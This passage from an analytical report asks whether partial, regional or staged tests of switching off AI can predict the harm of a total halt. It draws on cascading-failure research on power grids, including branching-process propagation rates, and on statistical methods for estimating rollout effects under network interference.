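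The outage is weaker evidence that failures spread through the whole system. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. Some dependencies did cross regions. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis product, could not use one kind of login anywhere in the world because the product called a service in Virginia. AWS did not publish how many leases could have expired before recovery stalled, so the threshold is unknown even for this outage.

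### How real systems differ from the network models

In the lattice and random-network models, a node counts as working if it can reach the main cluster, whether or not anything useful flows along the links. But a power grid also depends on how current flows. When a line fails, its current shifts to other lines according to physical laws and may overload a line hundreds of miles away.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and one standard test grid, using a simplified calculation of power flow. They compared the size of each blackout with connectivity loss, which measures how many generators the rest of the network can no longer reach. The correlation was only 0.48 across all the simulations, and 0.21 when the initial failures were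 random. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts.

That is a good reason to distrust a critical size calculated from a map of links, but it doesn't make partial tests safer. Connectivity loss underestimated many of the blackouts, and failures that jump long distances could appear far from the region the organisers are watching.

A second objection is that links between systems can prevent failures. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) describes simulations of the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, linked to a communication network. In the more realistic versions, a control centre used the network to spot overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed. After a random 5% of nodes failed, the grid kept more customers supplied when more of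 its nodes had communication links, even if local power cuts could disable the communication equipment. More links did harm only in an extreme version, where losing a communication node immediately disconnected the generators and customers at the same place.

With flow included, the simulated Polish power grid also deteriorated more gradually than the simple contagion model did as initial failures increased, although the grid was more vulnerable overall. Gradual deterioration would make partial tests more informative, because each larger test would show somewhat more damage.

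But these benefits depend on the control system staying on. In Korkali and colleagues' simulations, a grid without communication links didn't have this help in stopping a cascade. If AI coordinates a real grid or supply chain in a similar way, a total halt would remove that protection everywhere, while a regional test would leave it in place in neighboring regions.

Links between regions can also affect one region differently from the whole system. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models networks in which an overloaded node passes its load to its neighbours, which may then overload too. Adding some links between two networks cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the other could absorb excess load. With too many links, the chance rose again. Each link also added capacity, and therefore more load that could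 feed a cascade, so the largest cascades across both networks grew. A region that adds links to its neighbours could therefore do better in its own tests while the worst nationwide failure becomes larger.

### Whether anyone has measured a threshold

Buldyrev and Havlin helped build the original models. In the 2020 review, they and their coauthors present these models as demonstrations of possible mechanisms and say that precise predictions for a particular system need engineering detail. Valdez and colleagues add that the 2010 version of the random-network model can't be applied directly to a power grid and its control system. For example, splitting a grid into separate parts can stop a cascade, but in the model a part that separates from the main cluster fails.

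A threshold is still possible despite these objections, but it is not inevitable. In one overload model in the review, collapse was abrupt when nodes had little spare capacity and became gradual as they had more. Letting small isolated clusters keep working also made the damage more gradual. Giving enough nodes an independent supply, such as a battery, had the same effect in random networks. But on square lattices where nodes could depend on partners at any distance, even a little dependence left the collapse abrupt. A clinic with its own stock of medicines and a working paper system may therefore do more than protect its own patients, because it can keep serving people when the systems around it fail.

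None of these studies measured a threshold in a working society-wide service, and no such measurement may exist. The critical sizes come from simulations, and the experiments by Huang and colleagues used test software. Engineers may be able to predict the danger for a single computer service. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulations and software that imitates a service to predict when the service is vulnerable. This is feasible partly because engineers can look up how often the software retries. Nobody has comparable rules for how patients, shops and banks would respond to the loss of AI.

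A live test could locate the threshold only by crossing it, which might start the cascade the organisers fear. Passing a test gives at best a lower bound on the threshold. If a province with 5% of the population copes for three days in May, the test shows that a disturbance of that size did not spread within three days, with normal demand and AI still working elsewhere. The organisers can't assume the same result in January, when hospitals are fuller, or if the surrounding provinces had lost their AI too.

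## Can small cascades be used to predict large ones?

Small cascades can be used to predict large ones to some extent, at least on power grids. Small tests can't locate a threshold without crossing it, but organisers can count how many further failures each failure causes. Blackout researchers have done this for thousands of power-line outages and used the counts to estimate how often a small disturbance becomes a large one. Their research is probably the best case for learning about a total halt from partial tests, because they have years of records from a working system and most of the recorded events are small.

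### Parents and children

The usual model is a branching process, which scientists also use for family trees and the early spread of epidemics. Failures come in generations. The first generation contains the initial failures, the second contains the failures they cause, and so on until a generation has none. Every failure counts as a parent, even if it causes nothing further, and every failure after the first generation counts as a child. The propagation rate, λ, is the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly:

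λ = number of children / number of parents

Suppose a test begins with 20 failures, which lead to eight more, which lead to another two. Ten of the 30 failures came from earlier ones, so the rate is one third.

One initial failure leads to an average of λ failures in the next generation, λ² in the one after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

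If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures (a rate of 0.5), one initial failure leads to an average total of 2, including itself. The total is 5 at a rate of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9, and it has no limit at a rate of 1 or more. A cascade with a rate above 1 can still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until nothing is left that can fail. *Testing branching process estimators of cascading failure with data from a simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) gives the example of a system with 1,000 components in which one or a few fail at the start. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 2.5% at a rate of 1 and about 80% at a rate of 2.

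The expected total number of failures is also proportional to the number of initial failures. If each failure caused an average of 0.5 further failures in small tests, and organisers expected 10,000 initial failures in a total halt, they would forecast 20,000 failures altogether. This assumes that the average stays the same however many failures happen at once. The assumption fails if simultaneous failures use up a shared pool of fallback staff.

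### Fourteen years of line outages

*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) studies 10,942 automatic outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. It excludes planned outages, such as those for maintenance.

The researchers grouped the outages by timing. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came an hour or more after the previous one, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, they counted an outage as the start of a new generation if it came more than a minute after the previous one, because automatic protection usually finishes acting within a minute. This method produced 6,687 cascades, of which 84% stopped in the first generation. The average propagation rate was 0.28.

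Some of the apparent propagation was coincidence. When the researchers assigned random times to the same outages, they still measured a propagation rate of 0.08. They estimated that about 6% of the outages after the first in each cascade were unrelated to it.

The cascades that continued often jumped a long way. Half of the steps from one generation to the next covered more than 100 miles along the network, a third covered more than 200 and an eighth more than 400. In 60% of steps, the next outage was on neither the same line nor a neighbouring one.

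A cascade can spread beyond the tested region, so organisers who record failures only inside that region may undercount the further failures each failure causes. If the true average is 0.9 and they miss a third of these failures, they could estimate 0.6 and predict a total of 2.5 failures instead of 10. Dobson and colleagues had a similar problem because their records stopped at the edge of one utility's network.

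### Why the average rate misses long cascades

*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) calculated the rate separately for each step, or generation, of a cascade, using ten years of records with 8,864 outages. The 6,254 initial outages led to 1,143 in the next generation, a rate of 0.18. Those 1,143 led to another 434, a rate of 0.38. The average over all generations was 0.29, and the last column of the table shows how many outages this average would predict if it applied to every generation.

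| Steps after the initial outages | Recorded outages | Rate for this step | Predicted at a constant 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 | 1,814 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 | 526 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 | 153 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 | 44 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.61 | 13 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.97 | fewer than 1 |

Rates in later generations are erratic because few cascades lasted that long, but Dobson and Carreras put the long-run level at roughly 0.75. The average rate is much lower because most outages happen in the early generations. The average predicts the total number of outages well enough but predicts long cascades very badly. The longest cascade in the records had 110 generations.

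An organiser who observed only the first step would report a rate of 0.18 and expect a total of about 1.2 outages for each initial one, counting the initial outage, which is close to the true average of about 1.4. But once a cascade has reached the fourth step, the expected total for each outage, counted the same way, is about four.

The earlier paper *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) assumed a constant rate. When Dobson and Carreras let the rate rise, the branching process closely matched the recorded distribution of cascade sizes. However, they took the rates from the same records, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast of new cascades would be. *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data* (Dobson, 2012) also uses a branching process to predict the distribution of total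 outages from a given number of initial ones.

The rate may rise because each outage weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. It could also rise without any cascade getting worse, because the cascades that last are the ones that began in bad conditions. Suppose 90 of 100 initial failures happen on calm days with a rate of 0.1, and the other ten on stormy days with a rate of 0.8. The combined rate is 0.17 for the first step, 0.43 for the second and 0.71 for the third, although neither underlying rate has changed. If this explains the rise, tests held only on calm days would never reveal the higher rate.

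### Predicting long cascades from short ones

*Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) reports the most encouraging result for small tests. In the 14-year records, the chance of a cascade having exactly k generations was roughly proportional to 1/k³, so a cascade with two generations was about an eighth as common as one with a single generation. The same curve fitted the long cascades.

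Someone who already knew the shape of this curve could have estimated the chance of a long cascade almost entirely from short ones. The share of cascades that stopped in the first generation, 84%, is enough to set the exponent at about 3. The curve then gives a chance of about 0.5% that a cascade reaches ten generations, the same as Dobson calculated from the full records.

But finding the shape required years of records that included long cascades, and the exponent depends on conditions. During storms it fell to 2.2, which makes long cascades more common. The calculated chance of at least ten generations was 3.7% during storms and 0.4% at other times. It was 1.0% at peak hours and 0.4% off-peak. Using the non-storm figure for a storm would have underestimated the chance by a factor of about nine. A total halt, like a storm, would strain many places at once.

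All of this comes from one utility. Dobson suggests checking whether other infrastructures follow the same pattern, and nobody appears to have done this for the loss of AI.

### Two sectors that pass trouble back and forth

A total halt would affect many kinds of work, and a single rate can't describe how trouble moves between them. Researchers can instead arrange the rates in a matrix, with a row for each kind of parent and a column for each kind of child. Here is an invented example for transport and health care:

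| One failure in | Further failures in transport | Further failures in health care |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Health care | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A late delivery, for example, might force a clinic to cancel appointments, which might keep a sick driver off the road. In a test of transport alone, the organisers might count only transport failures, while health care still has AI and causes no further failures in transport. They would find a rate of 0.5 and predict a total of 2 failures for each initial one, including the initial failure. A test of health care alone would give the same answer.

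With both sectors disrupted, each failure causes an average of 0.9 others, so the average total is 10, including the first. If the first failure is in transport, about 5.6 of the ten are in transport and 4.4 in health care. Transport has nearly three times as many failures as predicted from the test of transport alone, because some of the failures it causes in health care cause further failures in transport.

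If the cross rate were 0.55 instead of 0.4, the combined rate would be 1.05, and a cascade could grow without limit. Small tests might still look safe. If the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption in these models, a cascade that starts with one failure has only about a 9% chance of growing indefinitely. Ten such cascades would all die out more than a third of the time. A total halt would probably start with far more failures, and with 100 of them, at least one would almost certainly set off an unlimited cascade.

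Coupling has this effect only if failures spread in both directions. Suppose transport failures affect health care at the original rate of 0.4, but health-care failures have no effect on transport. One transport failure then leads to a total of 2 failures in transport and 1.6 in health care. That is more than we would predict from the transport test, but the cascade would stay finite however much the cross rate rose.

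In a matrix of any size, the largest eigenvalue determines whether cascades die out, because it is the factor by which failures eventually grow or shrink from one generation to the next. It is 0.9 in the original two-sector example and 0.5 in the one-way version.

### Evidence on coupled failures

*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) applied this method to simulated cascades in a standard test grid with 118 nodes. It covered line outages, lost supply to customers, and nodes cut off from the rest of the grid. The propagation rate was 0.45 for line outages alone and 0.48 for lost supply alone. It rose to 0.55 when the two were considered together, and to 0.64 when cut-off nodes were included. Qi and colleagues concluded that studying only one kind of failure underestimates how far failures spread.

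If the rest of the analysis is right, these joint rates overstate the danger of coupling. In the fitted matrix, a line outage caused an average of 0.42 units of lost supply, but a unit of lost supply caused only 0.0018 line outages. Because the coupling is almost one-way, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is about 0.45, the same as for line outages alone. The figure of 0.55 comes from dividing all children by all parents regardless of type, so it includes lost supply that leads to almost nothing further.

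Qi and colleagues noticed the mismatch but attributed it to the Poisson assumption behind the matrix and considered 0.55 more reliable. Either way, one kind of failure does not predict the total damage well. The simulations are weaker evidence that a second kind of failure brings the system closer to unlimited growth.

Their method of filling in the matrix could be useful in AI tests, where organisers would often not know which failure caused which. It starts with a guess of 0.5 for every entry. It then divides the failures in each generation among their possible parents in proportion to the current rates, recalculates the rates from those shares, and repeats both steps until the rates settle. In the two-type simulations this took four to seven rounds.

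The method still needs cascades that pass through both sectors while neither has AI. If only transport loses AI, the organisers can measure how transport failures affect only a health service that still has it. In the invented example, AI in the other sector might prevent half of the failures that would otherwise spread there. The organisers would then measure a cross rate of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and even a careful calculation would predict about 3.3 failures instead of 10.

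Real loops between sectors may be uncommon. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) analysed European failures from a database of more than 2,375 serious incidents reported by news media worldwide. Fewer sectors drove cascades than many models suggested, and hardly any reports described effects from sectors depending on each other. This is some reason to expect a total closer to 3.6 than to 10, at least in ordinary emergencies. But journalists could easily miss a small effect returning to the sector where the trouble began, and these incidents did not involve every sector losing the same tool on the same day.

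Simulations also give reason for caution. In a study of coupled infrastructure systems, Carreras, Newman and colleagues found that coupling changes the threshold for cascades. A sector that is safely below its own threshold may therefore not be safe as part of a larger system.

### How many cascades it takes

Dobson and colleagues calculated in 2010 that 50 cascades are enough to estimate a single constant rate with a standard deviation of less than 0.06, provided the system is large. Estimating the probability of a moderate or large cascade from that rate takes 10 to 100 times fewer cascades than counting how often such cascades occur.

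But even a small error matters when the rate is close to 1. If the true rate is 0.5, an estimate that is off by 0.06 gives a predicted total between 1.8 and 2.3 instead of 2. If the true rate is 0.9, the same formula gives a smaller typical error, about 0.03, but the organisers could predict anywhere from about 8 to 14 failures.

Other estimates take more data:

| What the researchers wanted to estimate | Cascades needed |
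|---|---|
| A single constant rate | About 50 |
| The chance of ten or more generations, within a factor of 1.5 | About 1,000 |
| The distribution of sizes for one kind of failure | 900 to 1,900 |
| The joint distribution for two kinds of failure | 5,500 to 6,500 |

The second row comes from Dobson, who says that 1,000 cascades would take 1.3 years to collect. He seems to have divided by the yearly number of outages instead of cascades. The utility had about 478 cascades a year, so collecting 1,000 would take just over two years.

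The last two rows come from the simulations by Qi and colleagues. Without the branching process, they needed 37,000 to 39,000 cascades for two kinds of failure, so using it greatly reduces the number required. But if each AI withdrawal produced one cascade and a country held one withdrawal a week, collecting even 5,500 would take more than a century.

A single withdrawal could produce many separate cascades, since a province without AI might have hundreds of small failures on the first morning. These would help, but less than the same number of independent cascades, because they would all happen in the same week, with the same weather and level of demand, and many would overlap. Twenty withdrawals that produced 5,500 cascades would still cover only 20 sets of conditions. Organisers could also aim for a rough estimate of the matrix, which should take fewer cascades than estimating the full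 distribution, and use unplanned AI outages as extra data.

### When the rate changes

More data would not help if the rate in a total halt were different from the rate in the tests. In their 2010 simulations of a 300-node grid, Dobson and colleagues found that the rate rose quickly with the amount of power that customers used:

| Load compared with normal | Propagation rate | Expected total per initial failure |
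|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| 105% | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 125% | 0.65 | 2.9 |

Raising the load only 5% above normal almost doubled the rate. The branching process predicted the distribution of cascade sizes well in the first three cases but much less well at 125%, where an accurate prediction would be most useful. The researchers suspected that overloads were causing extra lines to fail in the first few generations.

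The rate doesn't always rise so sharply. In a 118-node grid, raising the load from normal to 30% above normal increased the rate only from 0.41 to 0.44. The main change was in the number of initial failures, which rose about sixfold. Organisers would therefore need to estimate both the rate and the number of initial failures for a total halt, and tests in quiet conditions might give a good estimate of only one.

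The rate could also fall as a cascade grows. Many blackouts stop before they reach the whole grid, possibly because disconnecting customers relieves the strain or because the grid splits into parts that keep working. An AI shutdown might relieve strain in a similar way. For example, a closed factory no longer needs deliveries, which leaves more lorries for hospitals. In that case, a rate measured in small tests would overestimate the damage from a total halt.

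### Counting failures after an AI withdrawal

Organisers would find it harder than a utility does to decide which failures count as children of an earlier one. The one-minute and one-hour cutoffs in the power-line studies match the speed of protective equipment and of operators respectively, but no such intervals are known for the loss of AI. A payroll mistake on Friday might keep staff at home on Monday, while a failed pharmacy order might affect a patient within the hour. When Dobson and colleagues started a new cascade after 30 minutes instead of an hour, the distances between generations of power-line failures hardly changed. Organisers of an AI test would have to check whether their own choice of intervals affected the results.

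Timing also doesn't show whether a failure spread from another one or was a delayed but direct effect of the withdrawal. Suppose a warehouse loses its AI ordering system on Monday and runs out of stock on Thursday. The shortage would look as if a failure on Wednesday had caused it, although the warehouse would have run out anyway. Counting such failures as spread could make the estimated propagation rate too high. Outage records have the same problem with storms, because one storm can bring down two lines a few minutes apart without either failure affecting the other.

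Clinics cancel appointments and deliveries arrive late every day, so some of these events would also follow a test failure by chance. Organisers could estimate how many by applying the same counting rules to a normal week, much as Dobson and colleagues used random times.

Even if these counts were too rough to predict the size of a large cascade, they might show which links to strengthen. *Opportunities and challenges for probabilistic models of cascading line outages* (Dobson, 2019, slides) describes a statistical model of which outages tend to follow which, and uses it to identify the lines most often involved in long cascades. Upgrading ten of those lines in the model reduced the chance of a cascade with at least ten generations from 0.22% to 0.12%.

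Dobson also warns that measures aimed only at small blackouts can sometimes make large ones more likely. Organisers who fixed whatever failed most often in their tests could therefore see fewer failures without making a total halt any safer. They would be more likely to make it safer if they first fixed the failures that spread furthest, even rare ones.

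## Can a rolling series of partial tests be extrapolated to a total halt?

Organisers can extrapolate a rolling series to a total halt if they withdraw AI from a growing share of users, chosen at random, and if each user's losses depend on combinations of only a few other users. They need to measure only the average loss at each share, whereas estimating a propagation rate would require tracing which failure caused which. But the forecast depends heavily on how many users those combinations involve, and small tests may not reveal that number.

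Statisticians treat this as a problem of experimental design, in which an experimenter gives a treatment to some people and wants to know what would happen if everyone had it. The total treatment effect is the average outcome with everyone treated minus the average outcome with nobody treated. Technology companies try to estimate it before they give a new feature to all their users. In a rolling test, the treatment is the loss of AI, so the total treatment effect is the average harm from a total halt.

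### Why comparing tested and untested users misleads

The obvious estimate of a total halt's effect is the difference in outcomes between users who lost AI and users who kept it. This works only if one user's loss of AI doesn't affect other users' outcomes. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and it can make the comparison badly wrong.

Suppose every business in a country loses 10% of its output if it loses its own AI. Each business also has two suppliers that can cover for each other, so it loses another 40% only if both suppliers lose AI. In a total halt, every business would lose 50%.

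The organisers withdraw AI from a random 20% of businesses. For 4% of businesses, both suppliers lose AI, which lowers average output by 1.6% among both tested and untested businesses. Tested businesses lose 11.6% of output on average, and untested ones lose 1.6%. The difference is 10 percentage points, and it would still be 10 if the organisers tested 90% of businesses, because subtracting one average from the other removes all the harm that businesses pass on to one another.

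Interference can also make a total halt look worse than it would be. Suppose two taxi firms carry 100 passengers a day each. One loses its AI dispatcher, and 30 of its passengers switch to the other. The firms now carry 70 and 130, so comparing them gives an apparent loss of 60. If both firms lost their dispatchers, passengers would have no reason to switch, and each firm might still carry 100.

### Extrapolating from a growing share of users

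Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, estimate the total effect from how average outcomes change as the treated share grows. They assume that each person's outcome is a sum of separate effects, each of which arises when everyone in some group of at most β people receives the treatment. In the supplier example, β is 2 because the largest group that matters is a pair of suppliers.

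If the organisers withdraw AI at random from a share x of businesses, any one business loses it with probability x, and any two both lose it with probability x². The average loss, as a percentage of output, is therefore:

L(x) = 10x + 40x²

Larger groups would add terms in x³, x⁴ and so on, up to x^β. The average loss is then a polynomial of degree β, and β + 1 measurements at different shares are enough to determine it. One of these can be the normal situation before the test. Here are the three measurements for the supplier example:

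| Share of businesses without AI | Average loss of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 3.6% |

The only quadratic curve through these points is 10x + 40x², which correctly predicts a 50% loss in a total halt. A straight line from zero through the last point predicts 18%.

The organisers can do this without a map of who supplies whom, because every pair of suppliers contributes to the coefficient of x² and the forecast needs only the total. This is a great advantage for an AI test, since few organisations know what their own software depends on.

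The method requires the share of the population treated to grow from one step to the next. Cortez and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn raising the share of users with a new feature from 1% to 20% in five steps. A rolling test that switches AI off in one province after another, each with a tenth of the population, measures the same point on the curve every time. Ten such tests would show how provinces differ but could not distinguish a straight line from a steep curve.

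### How small errors become large ones

The extrapolation magnifies any error in the measurements. With tests at 10% and 20%, the quadratic forecast for a total halt is:

predicted loss = 45 × L(20%) − 80 × L(10%) + 35 × L(0)

If the organisers measure the last loss as 3.8% instead of 3.6%, the forecast rises from 50% to 59%. If they measure the middle loss as 1.6% instead of 1.4%, the forecast falls from 50% to 34%. Few statistical agencies could measure a country's output over a few days that precisely.

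Cortez and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the variance of the forecast, which is its average squared error. For equal steps up to a largest tested share p, the bound contains the factor (β/p)^(2β):

| β | Largest share 10% | Largest share 20% | Largest share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 2 | 160,000 | 10,000 | 256 |
| 3 | 729 million | 11.4 million | 46,656 |

Since variance is a squared error, a 10,000-fold increase in variance allows the typical error to grow about 100-fold. The largest weight in the forecast above is 80, so the bound is fairly close here. With β = 3 and the same 20% limit, an error of 0.2 points in the last measurement would move the forecast by 91 points.

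Testing more people helps, because the bound is inversely proportional to the size of the population. But this reduces only errors that vary independently between people. A heatwave during the 20% stage would affect everyone, so averaging over millions of people wouldn't cancel its effect. Cortez and colleagues suggest correcting for such changes by watching people whom the treatment never affects. In an AI test, their suppliers and colleagues would also have to keep AI, and finding such people would take some of the knowledge of the network that the method is meant to avoid needing.

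The method also assumes that the network of dependencies stays the same from stage to stage. During a real withdrawal, businesses would look for new suppliers, staff would get better at working by hand, and backlogs would grow. By the last stage, some users would have been without AI for much longer than others, so the organisers could easily mistake the effects of a longer test for those of a larger one.

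In simulations by Cortez and colleagues, their estimator was right on average, while comparisons between treated and untreated people remained biased even in large populations. The simulations had no measurement noise, and the outcomes followed a polynomial of the degree the estimator assumed. They are good evidence that the method works when its assumption holds, but not evidence about whether the assumption would hold in a society without AI.

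### When the curve has a different shape

Cortez and colleagues warn that their assumption generally excludes threshold models, in which harm appears only when enough of a person's contacts receive the treatment, and saturation models, in which treating more contacts eventually makes no difference. Both usually require a β as large as the number of people who can affect the outcome.

Small changes to the supplier example show how much this matters. In each row of the table, a business loses 10% of its output without its own AI and another 40% if all its suppliers stop, so a total halt always cuts output by 50%. The organisers test 10% and 20% of businesses and fit a quadratic curve.

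| Suppliers of each business | True β | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% | Forecast for a total halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | 1.40% | 3.60% | 50% |
| Five, any of which is enough | 5 | 1.00% | 2.01% | about 10.5% |
| Two, each with two suppliers of its own | 6 | 1.48% | 4.15% | about 69% |

A business with five suppliers almost never loses all of them in a small test. Even if half of all businesses lost AI, the average loss would be only 6.25%. Because backups protect businesses during the tests, the results don't show what would happen if every backup failed together.

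In the last row, a supplier stops if it loses its own AI or if both of its suppliers lose theirs. This extra link in the supply chain raises β from 2 to 6, so the organisers would need seven measurements instead of three. The quadratic forecast is too high because many of the failures overlap, and a supplier that has already stopped can't stop again when its suppliers fail.

Extrapolation can fail completely when regions share a reserve. In the earlier example of ten regions with a common pool of fallback staff, there is no shortage until more than four regions lose AI. The shortages measured at 0, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% are therefore all zero. A polynomial that fits them exactly, with no more terms than the five measurements can determine, is zero everywhere. It predicts no shortage in a total halt, when the country would be 600 people short. Extrapolating the number of staff that regions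 borrow would still reveal the shortage, so the organisers should extrapolate that number as well as the harm.

Random selection can also miss damage that spreads only from a concentrated area above a critical size, because it scatters the failures.

When β is unknown, Cortez and colleagues recommend choosing a low value, because high-degree polynomials swing wildly outside the measured range. This is sensible for a company that wants a stable estimate, but it could be dangerous for a total halt, because the interactions that a low β leaves out may cause most of the harm. In the supplier example, setting β = 1 gives a forecast loss of 18% when the actual loss is 50%.

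Even if the organisers don't know β, the 18% is still useful as a minimum if each additional withdrawal does at least as much harm as the one before. If they could assume only that the average loss never falls as more users lose AI, the minimum would be the 3.6% they had already measured. Even that assumption can fail. If the second taxi firm had room for only 20 of the 30 passengers who switched, and the other ten stayed at home, the two firms together would lose ten passengers when one firm lost AI and none when both did.

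### Testing whole regions

A government would probably find it easier to withdraw AI from whole regions than from scattered users. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2025) studies a design that can do this. The experimenter first selects some clusters of people, such as regions, and then treats a growing share of the people inside them.

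Suppose the organisers may withdraw AI from no more than 10% of the population. They could select regions that contain 20% of the population and withdraw AI from half the people there. They would then extrapolate from 50% instead of 10%, and multiply the result by five because the regions contain only a fifth of the population. For β = 3, this reduces the factor in the variance bound from 729 million to 46,656, but differences between the selected regions and the rest add a source of error.

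The gain was large in simulations with β = 3 on a network of Amazon products that customers tended to buy together. The treatment reached 10% of the network in every case:

| Where the treatment was concentrated | Share treated there | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in particular | 10% | 38 |
| In a random fifth of the network | 50% | 0.32 |
| In clusters of products with similar features | 50% | 0.22 |
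| In clusters based on the network's links | 100% | 0.024 |

Provinces may resemble the clusters of similar products more than the clusters based on links, because governments rarely draw borders around supply chains. The outcomes were artificial, and concentrating the treatment brought little or no benefit when β was 1 or 2.

Concentration reduces variance but biases the estimate, which omits some of the harm that arises only when people in different regions lose AI together. If all the effects are harmful, the estimate is too low on average. This bias disappears when β is 1 because each effect then depends on only one person's loss of AI.

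In the original supplier example, suppose only a quarter of businesses have both suppliers in the same region. The country has ten regions of equal size, and the organisers switch AI off completely in one of them, measure losses across the whole country and multiply the total by ten. Averaged over the ten possible choices of region, their estimate of the loss from a total halt is 20%, while the actual loss would be 50%. The 20% consists of the 10% that each business loses without its own AI and a quarter of the 40% loss from supply failures. The estimate omits the other 30 points because no single-region test disables suppliers in two regions.

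Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues give a formula for the largest possible bias, but it appears to underestimate it. Their maximum is (q − p)/q times the effects that cross boundaries, where q is the share treated inside the selected clusters. In the example this is 0.9 × 30, or 27 points, but the estimate is 30 points too low. Their exact expression for the bias implies that this maximum is a minimum when all effects are harmful. Organisers should allow for the possibility that the estimate misses all of the cross-border harm.

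Testing several regions together recovers some of it:

| Regions without AI at once | Average forecast for a total halt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 9 | 47% |
| 10 (total halt) | 50% |

The organisers can also apply the polynomial method to regions. One region without AI causes an average national loss of 2.0%, and two together cause 4.67%. A quadratic curve through these figures and zero predicts the full 50% loss when all ten regions lose AI. But getting those averages exactly would require all ten single-region tests and all 45 two-region tests. An estimate from a few pairs could be far off, particularly if one pair contained most of the country's wholesalers. The quadratic would also fail if the harm appeared only when three or more regions lost AI together, as it does with the shared pool of staff. Similar problems arise in choosing which sectors should lose AI together.

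Another option is a randomised saturation design, in which the organisers randomly assign each region a shutdown share, perhaps 20% in one, 50% in another and 80% in a third. Karwa and Airoldi (2026) report in *Minimax designs and estimators for causal inference under network interference* that Baird and colleagues worked out how to choose such shares in 2018. The design shows how losses grow inside a region at high shares that a nationwide test might never reach. But the usual analysis assumes that interference stays inside each region, so it doesn't account for harm that spreads between regions.

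Even when no harm crosses borders, a country has few regions to learn from. Karwa and Airoldi prove that, in this case, the best achievable worst-case squared error is inversely proportional to the number of clusters. Ten provinces with a million people each are therefore closer to ten observations than to ten million. If the experimenters don't know who belongs to which cluster when they choose whom to treat, the error can grow by a factor exponential in cluster size. The polynomial method avoids this increase only by assuming a low β.

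### Whether the tests can reveal β

Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues do not cover how to choose β in their paper. One simple check is to fit a curve to all but one stage of the rolling test and see whether it predicts the stage left out. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) proposes repeating this for every stage and choosing the model that predicts best.

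With two suppliers per business, this check works well. A straight line through the losses at 0 and 10% predicts a loss of 2.8% at the next stage, but the organisers measure 3.6%, which shows that the line is wrong. With five suppliers, the line predicts 2.00% and they measure 2.01%. The line passes the check, yet it predicts a loss of about 10% in a total halt, when the actual loss would be 50%. An accurate prediction of the next small stage is therefore weak evidence about a much larger one.

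*Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (Tiwari and Basu, 2026) proposes a more formal procedure. The analyst starts with β = 1 and calculates the part of each person's outcome that the model doesn't explain. If this part is related to which of the person's neighbours received the treatment, the model has missed some interference, so the analyst rejects it and tries β = 2, continuing until a model passes.

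This procedure needs a map of the network, so organisers would lose the main advantage of the polynomial method. Tiwari and Basu also say they can't yet apply the procedure directly to β, because the number of possible groups can far exceed the number of people in the experiment. A model that passes may still be wrong in a way the test was unlikely to detect.

There may be no general way to extrapolate from partial tests to a total halt. Many models of interference use an exposure mapping, a rule that summarises everything about other people's treatment that could matter to a given person, such as how many neighbours received it. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) proves that no statistical test can reliably check such a rule against every more complicated alternative. In the worst case, the chance of rejecting a correct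 rule and the chance of accepting a wrong one add up to at least 100%, which is no better than ignoring the data and tossing a coin.

Their proof is easiest to follow in a case without interference. Suppose each person's outcome is good or bad. In one possible world, a coin toss for each person fixes their outcome, and the treatment has no effect. In another, the coin toss fixes each person's outcome without the treatment, and the treatment always reverses it. An experimenter sees each person either with or without the treatment, never both, so finds the same random mixture of good and bad outcomes in both worlds. Adding more people would not help, because the same uncertainty applies to each new person.

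The theorem doesn't directly settle whether tests can reveal β, because a limit on β is not an exposure mapping. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (2026) makes a related proposal to which the theorem does apply: testing whether an outcome depends only on the share of people treated within a certain distance. Such a test could help organisers decide how large a region has to be to contain most of the interference. But if it found no problem at 50 km, it might still have missed harm that travelled further.

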